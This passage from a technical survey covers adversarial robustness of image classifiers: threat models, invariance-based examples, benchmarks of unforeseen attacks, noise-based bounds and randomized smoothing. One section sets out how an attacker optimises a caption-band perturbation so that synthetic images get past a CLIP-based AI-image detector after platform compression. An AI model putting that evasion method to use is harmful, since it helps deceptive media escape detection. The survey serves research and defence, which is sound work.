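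Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) point out in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* that some changes, such as turning a sunny street scene into a snowy one, have no known formula. They train a generative model on unlabelled images to make the conversion, then search its settings for the version that the classifier handles worst. The resulting set covers weather changes that no norm ball of reasonable size could contain, but only as well as the generative model has learned to imitate them.

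Perceptual distance is difficult to measure, although it seems the natural way to define a small change. The best measures of visual similarity compare the internal values that a neural network computes for two images. Gilmer and colleagues observe that these measures therefore rely on the kind of system whose robustness is in doubt.

For text and software, the size of a change is often the wrong thing to limit. Removing the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, so rules for word substitution usually limit which words may replace which, as well as how many may change. A malware author can change any amount of a file as long as the program still works. Gilmer and colleagues found two defences for malware detectors that allowed the attacker only a few changes to the list of features the detector computes, even though real malware authors already write viruses that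 encrypt their main code and scramble the routine that decrypts it.

### When the true label changes inside the set

Adversarial risk is calculated using the original label for every altered version of an input. If the perturbation budget is large enough, some altered versions belong to another class, and a model that classifies them correctly is marked wrong, which lowers its robust accuracy.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the usual kind, the model's answer changes although the true label doesn't. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the model keeps its original answer. In one example from the paper, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model trained to ignore such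 changes still labels it 3.

They argue that no choice of budget avoids both errors. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a member of another class. Some larger changes, such as shifting the whole picture, don't change the class. A model trained with a budget of at most ε* may still misclassify images with these harmless changes. If the budget is above ε*, training teaches the model to give the old label to an image whose class has changed.

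A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one.

They tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the images of other digits for the closest match, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. They then asked several people to label the result, and counted a success if more than 70% agreed on a new digit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images, and people altering digits by hand succeeded on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. At 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to a brightness of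 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background, which is often enough to turn one digit into another.

One model had a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget. It agreed with people on 60% of the digits that the program had altered and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was mathematically sound, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, which was wrong for most of the hand-altered digits.

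Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained for robustness in a norm ball were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same even for MNIST models trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1.

How much this matters for photographs is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 on RobustBench allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1 on a 224 × 224 image, about a third of that. A smaller change than the one in this example could still alter an image's true class, but current budgets for photographs are much less likely to allow this than the large ones used on MNIST. Tramèr and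 colleagues expect the problem to appear in photographs once models withstand larger changes.

### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

If the budget is small enough to preserve the label, the threat model is consistent, but it may not describe any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a random image from the data and may add a change whose norm is at most ε. Gilmer's group then looked for real attackers who face such a limit, and sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit.

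| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A voicemail with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
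| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers the required content or function | Spam or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They could find no compelling example for the first row, which is the closest to a small norm ball. People who watch an illegal stream don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A subtler attack would often be harder to trace, but an attacker who can't manage one can still use an obvious attack.

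Papers on defences often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. The best-known physical attack on stop signs used visible stickers, and its changes were small only in that they covered a limited number of pixels.

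They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary image wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack more effective. On ImageNet, it succeeds on 37% of images against the early adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the last section, and on 23% against the undefended one.

A defence designed for one norm ball may help little against attacks outside it. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with an MNIST model that nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they let an attacker change only background pixels, but by any amount, the digit stayed readable and accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no access to the model's parameters. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

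One reply is that the norm ball was meant as a precise test problem, not as a description of an attacker. Researchers can't easily score a model on arbitrary new images, because somebody has to label them first. With a small norm ball, they can give every altered image the label of the original. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the problem in 2014 because it was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, however, the best methods trained models directly on the norm-ball attack, and those models didn't seem to withstand other attacks.

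Goodfellow is himself one of the authors of the 2018 critique, and he disagrees with part of it in a separate passage. He thinks that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM reaches only a vanishingly small part of the input space, but against most undefended models it almost always finds an error there. He also thinks that a developer should weigh the loss of ordinary accuracy by how often attackers appear. In the ResNet-50 example, adversarial training costs 13.96 points of ordinary accuracy and adds 29.22 points under attack. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers who stay within the budget, the defence improves overall accuracy when

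29.22 × p > 13.96 × (1 − p), or p > 32%.

For another defence, Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot in which the threshold is 7.1%. Neither figure applies to attackers who ignore the budget.

A second argument for norm balls is that they set a minimum standard for robustness. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can also make tiny changes to pixels, so a model that fails in a small norm ball also fails against this stronger attacker. A poor score in the ball is therefore good evidence of vulnerability, but because the stronger attacker has other options, a good score is no evidence of safety. The argument doesn't hold for attackers whose options don't include the ball, such as someone who can hang a sign in the street but can't adjust each pixel in a car's camera.

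### Testing against attacks the developer did not foresee

Gilmer and colleagues suggest a more practical test, in which researchers collect several kinds of change that preserve content and leave some out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), training 48 networks against eight attacks on 100 ImageNet classes. Three attacks use norm balls (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). The others warp the image, alter it in the compressed JPEG format, or add fog, snow or Gabor noise, a striped texture. Each attack uses a gradient search to find the most damaging settings.

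Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a model's score for each attack is its accuracy relative to the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means that, averaged over six attack budgets, the model does as well as networks trained for that attack. The scores are then averaged over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against the six other attacks |
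|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with a small ℓ∞ budget tripled the score against the other attacks. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the score against the other attacks by almost 5 points. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the wrong budget. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together doubled the computation and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Some methods that use no attacks also helped. For example, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2.

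In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and made eight of them the core of the benchmark. The new attacks include wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and a glitch effect that looks like a corrupted file. Developers may not train on the test attacks. The main score is now the mean accuracy over the eight core attacks on ImageNet.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Mean over eight unforeseen attacks | Lowest of the eight |
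|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

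Adversarial training again helps against attacks that the developer didn't train on. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, which has no resistance to the ℓ∞ attack, has nearly twice the mean score of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a much larger and newer network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The result does show that a model can fail against attacks within the norm ball and still withstand some other attacks.

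The result for DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, needs more caution. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with two AutoAttack attacks, DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%. The eight other attacks also use PGD, so its leading score of 27.7% may be too high as well.

The mean over attacks also overstates how robust the models are to an attacker who can choose among the eight. Such an attacker can do at least as well as the most effective single attack, so accuracy can't exceed the figure in the last column. For ConvNeXt-base that figure is 2.5%, from the polygon attack, although the model keeps 47.9% accuracy against the wood-grain pattern.

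The benchmark also separates the type of change from the choice between average and worst case, two things that Rice and colleagues found studies often confuse. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the eight attacks, which include snow and warping, with random settings to measure the average case and with optimised settings to measure the worst case. Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations lowered accuracy under random settings from 55.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 43.2%, but raised accuracy under optimised settings from 1.6% to 13.9%.

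The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small network from the same family, scored 12% when the attacker had its parameters. It scored 68% when the attacker instead optimised the images against a ResNet-50 before submitting them, not far below the 75% it reached with random settings.

These figures mean little if the attacks make the images unrecognisable, so Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to classify the images and took the majority of four answers for each. People were right on 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals. The exception was the glitch attack, where people were right on 80.2% of the images and rated another 16% as too corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the images that models misclassify under this attack may therefore not be adversarial examples.

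Training on perceptual distance, which was meant to protect against many kinds of change at once, gave a ResNet-50 a mean score of 26.2% on a 100-class version of the benchmark, compared with 25.0% for ℓ2 training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's internal features raised the score to 29.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, points out that theory gives little help in predicting which new attacks a defence will withstand, and that most research on unforeseen attacks still concerns changes that people can't see.

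### What happens to an image after the attacker lets go of it

A threat model may also have to cover changes to an input after the attack. For example, someone who posts an AI-generated picture on a social platform doesn't control the file that an AI-image detector receives. The platform resizes and compresses the picture, and other users may repost a screenshot. A pattern that fools the detector in the original file may not survive this processing, in which case the posted picture isn't an adversarial example in practice.

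Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, include the processing in the attack. If t is a random combination of resizing, compression and screenshot effects, the attacker in effect looks for

max over δ in Δ(x) of E_t[ ℓ(h(t(x + δ)), y) ].

This combines a worst case with an average, since the attacker chooses δ but t is random. The attacker can use PGD to search for δ if each processing step has a smooth approximation that the gradient can pass through. The attacker may change only a band at the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme would have its caption. The band covers 22% of the height, and no pixel value in it may change by more than 16/255.

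One study tested a detector of synthetic images built on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, using photographs and pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random synthetic picture as more likely to be synthetic than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack lowered the AUC from 0.996 on unaltered images to 0.705 and raised the share of synthetic pictures accepted as real from 5.5% to 78%. A single pattern used on every picture was less effective, lowering the AUC to 0.923 and raising the share accepted as real to 34.5%.

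The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Budhkar and colleagues give an accuracy of 88.5% under the stronger attack, but if half the test images are synthetic and the detector misses 78% of those, its accuracy can't exceed 61%. Elsewhere they report an AUC of 0.938 and a miss rate of 35.6% for what they describe as the same detector and the same band. The attack works according to all of these figures, but it is unclear whether it gets a third of the synthetic pictures past the detector or three quarters. The figures also combine the effect of the attack with that of the processing. Separating the two would require the detector's score on pictures that had gone through the platform without an attack.

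## How can a model that rarely errs on random noise have an error close to almost every input?

For the linear classifier described earlier, the worst change to a CIFAR-10 image moved the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. The same geometry links two quantities that researchers usually measure separately: how often a model errs on an image with random noise added, and how far that image is from the nearest input the model gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that it should not be surprising to find adversarial examples so close to ordinary images.

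### The half-space picture

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each of an image's n values. Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy copy keeps the original's label. If a linear model classifies the clean image x correctly, its error set is a half-space, everything on the far side of a flat boundary from x.

Let d be the distance from x to that boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The error rate under noise is therefore

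μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If the model errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is 2.33σ = 0.23 from x. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at σ√n = 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise. The model classifies 99% of these copies correctly, yet it has an error 24 times closer to x. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

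Almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary, and that part has no effect. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already reported that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to √n. Ford and colleagues' formula also includes the error rate, and shows how slowly the distance to the nearest error grows as that rate falls.

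| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

To withstand perturbations up to the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a linear model could misclassify at most about three in ten million noisy copies of an image. A test on a few thousand copies could not distinguish such a model from one that errs a hundred times as often.

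### How closely do networks follow the formula?

A network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured both sides of the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network errs on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. Their CIFAR-10 networks were trained normally, on noisy images or adversarially. They tested only the first two kinds on ImageNet because they knew of no released robust ImageNet model.

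Most of the plotted points, each showing medians for 50 images, lie close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network departs from the line the most, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise would predict. On average, training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training did more for the noise level and adversarial training did more for the distance. Since PGD can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

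Single images can deviate much more from the formula. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when the attack accepted any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of the noisy copies would fall on the wrong side, so either the network gives a wrong label to far more than 0.1% of the copies, or this part of its boundary is not flat.

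An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to this pattern. It resists small ℓ∞ changes, but with noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network comparing each pixel with a threshold, which works on digits because nearly every pixel is black or white. A small change can't push a black or white pixel across the threshold, but larger random noise often can. Robustness in a norm ball around clean images therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy in noise.

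### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

For images that already contain noise, a theorem can replace the measured fit. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers every error set, however irregular. If a share μ of the noisy copies of x are errors, and μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The two sides are equal when the error set is a half-space. For a given error rate, no other shape keeps the typical noisy copy further from an error. In a fuller version of the theorem, the share of noisy copies within ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error and at least 99.6% are within 0.5.

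The theorem establishes nothing comparable about the clean image x, which sits at the centre of the noise, where noisy copies practically never land. In the half-space example with a 1% error rate, correcting the model's answer everywhere within a distance of 5 from x would affect almost no noisy copies, because noise lengths cluster around 5.54 with a standard deviation of only 0.07. The error rate would stay at 1% and the theorem would still hold, but the nearest error to x would be 5 away instead of 0.23.

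For clean images, then, the argument depends on the measurements in the last subsection. Real networks can also behave differently closer to the clean image than the shell where its noisy copies lie. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest slightly below that noise level and rose as the images became cleaner.

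Ford and colleagues also checked how close networks come to the limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running PGD from every copy. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the largest the theorem allows. A developer who wants noisy images to be further from errors therefore has to reduce the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues found that most of the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from this reduction.

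### Errors too rare to find by sampling

A similar inequality can apply to the data themselves, without added noise, if the data have the right geometry. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, builds such a dataset. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere it is on.

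They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but kept every altered point on its original sphere, so its true label could not change. The attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

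Gilmer and colleagues prove that the mean distance to an error on the inner sphere is at most roughly −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where μ is now the ordinary error rate on that sphere. In 500 dimensions, lowering the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. The limit holds for any classifier with that error rate, and the mean distances for three quite different networks came close to it.

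In the simplest of the three models, ordinary training can reduce the average loss while increasing the worst-case loss. The model's boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies every possible point correctly only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. The wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the axis with the worst coefficient. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect set of coefficients, the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps PGD could find errors.

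With unlimited new training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples, so the spheres don't make errors inevitable.

Photographs and digits lack the symmetry of a sphere, so the limit doesn't carry over directly. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues placed a half-space along a direction of large variation to construct an error set that contains 1% of MNIST images but lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3. A low but non-zero test error on MNIST therefore doesn't by itself force errors to be as close as the ones attacks find.

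### How many more examples does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculate how much data is needed in a setting where ordinary classification is easy. Inputs from the two classes follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions with means θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, and the standard deviation of each coordinate is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

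A single labelled example is then enough for an ordinary error rate of at most 1%. Averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d achieves the same error rate against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error rate close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

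To see where the extra requirement comes from, suppose that d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 4.5. A single example is a poor estimate of θ, because the noise in each entry is several times larger than the signal. But a model that uses this example as its weights errs on only about 0.5% of new inputs, because the noise mostly cancels across the 3,072 entries.

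An attacker can make the noise in the weights add up instead. The ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, as in the earlier linear case. That norm is about 3.7 per entry, while the average margin is 1 per entry, so an ε of 0.27 removes the average margin and the model gets about half of its inputs wrong. If the model averages 55 examples, the attacker needs an ε of 0.98 to do the same. No amount of data can raise this threshold above 1, because at that ε the attacker can make the two class means coincide.

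In the proof, the attacker applies one fixed change to every input in a class and doesn't need to know the classifier. The lower bound therefore also applies to a distribution shift that makes the worst such change to each class.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, much like MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to MNIST networks, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust, but the same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images under attack was only 47%.

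### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

The half-space formula can also show that a classifier has no errors near a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a second classifier g from any trained classifier f. To label an image x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common answer.

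Suppose that f gives one label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, R is 0.23. The figure is the same as before because Φ⁻¹(0.99) = −Φ⁻¹(0.01).

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues suppose that an attacker changes x by δ, which moves all the noisy copies by δ. They then ask which base classifier with a 99% share at x would lose the most votes. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which in the example is 91% after a move of 0.1, 63% after 0.2 and 50% after 0.23. Every other base classifier with the same share at x keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about f. No larger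 guarantee is possible from p alone, because for any longer change there is some f with the same p whose vote would flip.

The guarantee holds for g because moving x by a distance that is small relative to the noise only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. But f classifies each image on its own, and p doesn't limit what f does at any single point. f could misclassify an image only 0.01 from x, or even x itself, without changing the vote, because noisy copies almost never land that close to x.

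A 1% error rate in noise thus guarantees that g gives the same answer everywhere within 0.23 of the input, but it doesn't guarantee this for f. A linear f is the same classifier as g, and its nearest error is exactly 0.23 away, but if f is a network, its nearest error could be much closer. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, whose vote is correct only if f labels most noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images.

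Nobody can calculate p exactly for a network, so "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" estimates a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is too large. Even if every copy receives the same label, the test shows only that p is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, as the paper's ImageNet results with a ResNet-50 show.

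| Noise level σ | Correct without an attack | Correct and guaranteed within an ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% for a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% for a radius of 1, 19% for a radius of 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% for a radius of 3 |

The noise in the first row has a typical length of 97 on a 224 × 224 image, nearly 200 times the guaranteed radius. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

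The guarantee is also narrow under other threat models. For such an image, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius at most about 0.33/255, far below the 4/255 that RobustBench uses.

### Are adversarial errors and noise errors one phenomenon?

Ford and colleagues describe the two kinds of error as manifestations of the same phenomenon, so they expect improving one kind of robustness to improve the other. They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which contains test images with common corruptions at five levels of severity. The table shows their published results averaged by type of corruption, excluding Gaussian noise because one of the networks was trained on it.

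| Training | Three other kinds of noise | Twelve blurs, weather effects and digital changes | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| Adversarial | 77.8% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 88.1% | 79.4% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by an average of 19 points on the noise corruptions but only one point on the other twelve. That one-point gain depends on glass blur, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2%. Accuracy fell on seven of the fifteen corruptions. The largest losses were on fog, from 90.4% to 72.7%, and contrast, from 92.2% to 77.0%. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% on contrast. Accuracy fell by seven points on brightness and by three or fewer on each of elastic distortion, defocus blur, snow and motion blur.

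Training on Gaussian noise was even worse for contrast, with an accuracy of 58.9%. The half-space argument depends on noise that is independent in every pixel. Fog and lower contrast change pixels together, often by a large amount, so the argument gives no reason to expect an improvement on them.

Results on noisy images can depend heavily on small details of the test. When Ford and colleagues added the most severe Gaussian noise to ImageNet images in memory, a network trained on noise classified 57% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the effect of the compression.

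Ford and colleagues also suggest using noise to check proposed defences, because measuring accuracy in noise doesn't require an attack. Several ImageNet defences that Athalye's group had shown to hide gradients also failed to improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing the check is a useful warning, but the MNIST network would fail it despite being robust in its norm ball.

Later papers disagree about corruptions in general. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude from experiments in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports that greater adversarial robustness doesn't imply greater robustness to corruptions. It finds that training on simple noise beats almost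 all earlier defences on ImageNet's corruption benchmark.

Kireev and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the budget used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network reached about 74.6% accuracy. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%. The best budget for corruptions is therefore much smaller than the one that gives the most adversarially robust model. Earlier comparisons had mostly used published models without adjusting the budget. Even with a well-chosen budget, accuracy on fog and contrast fell, and the mean gain on a 100-class version of ImageNet was less than one point.

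The evidence is more favourable for random noise itself. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small adversarial change for 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. At least one random change caused an error on 2.6% of the images when the changes were up to five times as large as the attack, and on 41% when they were up to ten times as large. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94% of images, but random changes ten times as large caused errors on only 2.5% of those.

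These results support the claim that noise rarely hits the nearby errors, but they don't fit the half-space formula exactly. In 3,072 dimensions, the formula predicts that random changes ten times as long as the distance to the boundary would expose an error on about 3 in 100,000 images, far fewer than 41%. A moderate difference in distance can explain this gap because the normal distribution has thin tails. The formula would predict 41% if the random changes were about 16 times as long as the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues measured each attack along a single direction, so they may have missed closer errors.

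They also found that training on large random noise reduced accuracy substantially without making attacks much harder, whereas Ford and colleagues had found a moderate benefit. The experiments used different networks and tasks, so the effect of noise training probably depends on how the developer does it. Kireev and colleagues, for example, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0% by adding noise to half of the training images instead of all.

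Errors in noise can't be the only source of adversarial examples. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives limits that hold even for a classifier that makes no ordinary errors, because an attacker with a large enough budget can make inputs from different classes indistinguishable. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 values, a classifier that knew θ exactly would practically never err on ordinary inputs, yet a budget of 1 would reduce any classifier to guessing. Such a large change can alter an input's true label, so this limit may matter little for the small budgets used on photographs. For those budgets, the half-space formula remains a good estimate of the distance from a typical image to its nearest error.

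## What lies between the average case and the worst case?

Random noise almost never causes the errors that an attacker finds, so the mean loss over a perturbation set can be tiny even when the maximum is huge. Several measures fall between the mean and the maximum. Some limit how far the whole distribution of images may move, and others change how the losses inside a perturbation set are combined. Both are easier to understand if adversarial risk is written as an average over a shifted distribution.

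### The attacker as a distribution shift

An attacker who alters every image in a distribution P produces a new distribution, Q. A transport plan describes how to turn P into Q by moving probability from old images to new ones, keeping the labels fixed. Plans differ in the length of their longest move, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞(P, Q), is the smallest such length. If W∞(P, Q) is at most ε, Q can be made from P without moving any image by more than ε.

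For a norm ball of radius ε,

E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ] = max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(h(x), y) ].

The left side is adversarial risk, and the right side is the highest average-case risk on any distribution within ε of P. The proof shows that neither side can exceed the other.

1. Take any Q within ε of P. Its transport plan moves each image x to places inside the norm ball around x, where the loss is at most the maximum over that ball. Averaging over all images shows that the risk on Q is at most the adversarial risk.
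2. Now move each image to the point in its ball where the loss is highest. No image moves by more than ε, so the resulting distribution is one of those allowed on the right side. Its average loss is exactly the adversarial risk.

The second step assumes that each ball contains a worst point. With the zero-one loss there may be none, for example if the attacker can get arbitrarily close to the edge of the error set but cannot reach an error within the budget. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that some published definitions of adversarial risk are not rigorous, and carefully work out the connection to ∞-Wasserstein sets.

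The equality also helps when an attacker has tampered with the training data. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) considers an attacker who moves each training image by at most ε. Distance is symmetric, so the original distribution is within ε of the altered one. The adversarial risk on the altered data is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the original data. Adversarial training lowers this bound without using the original images.

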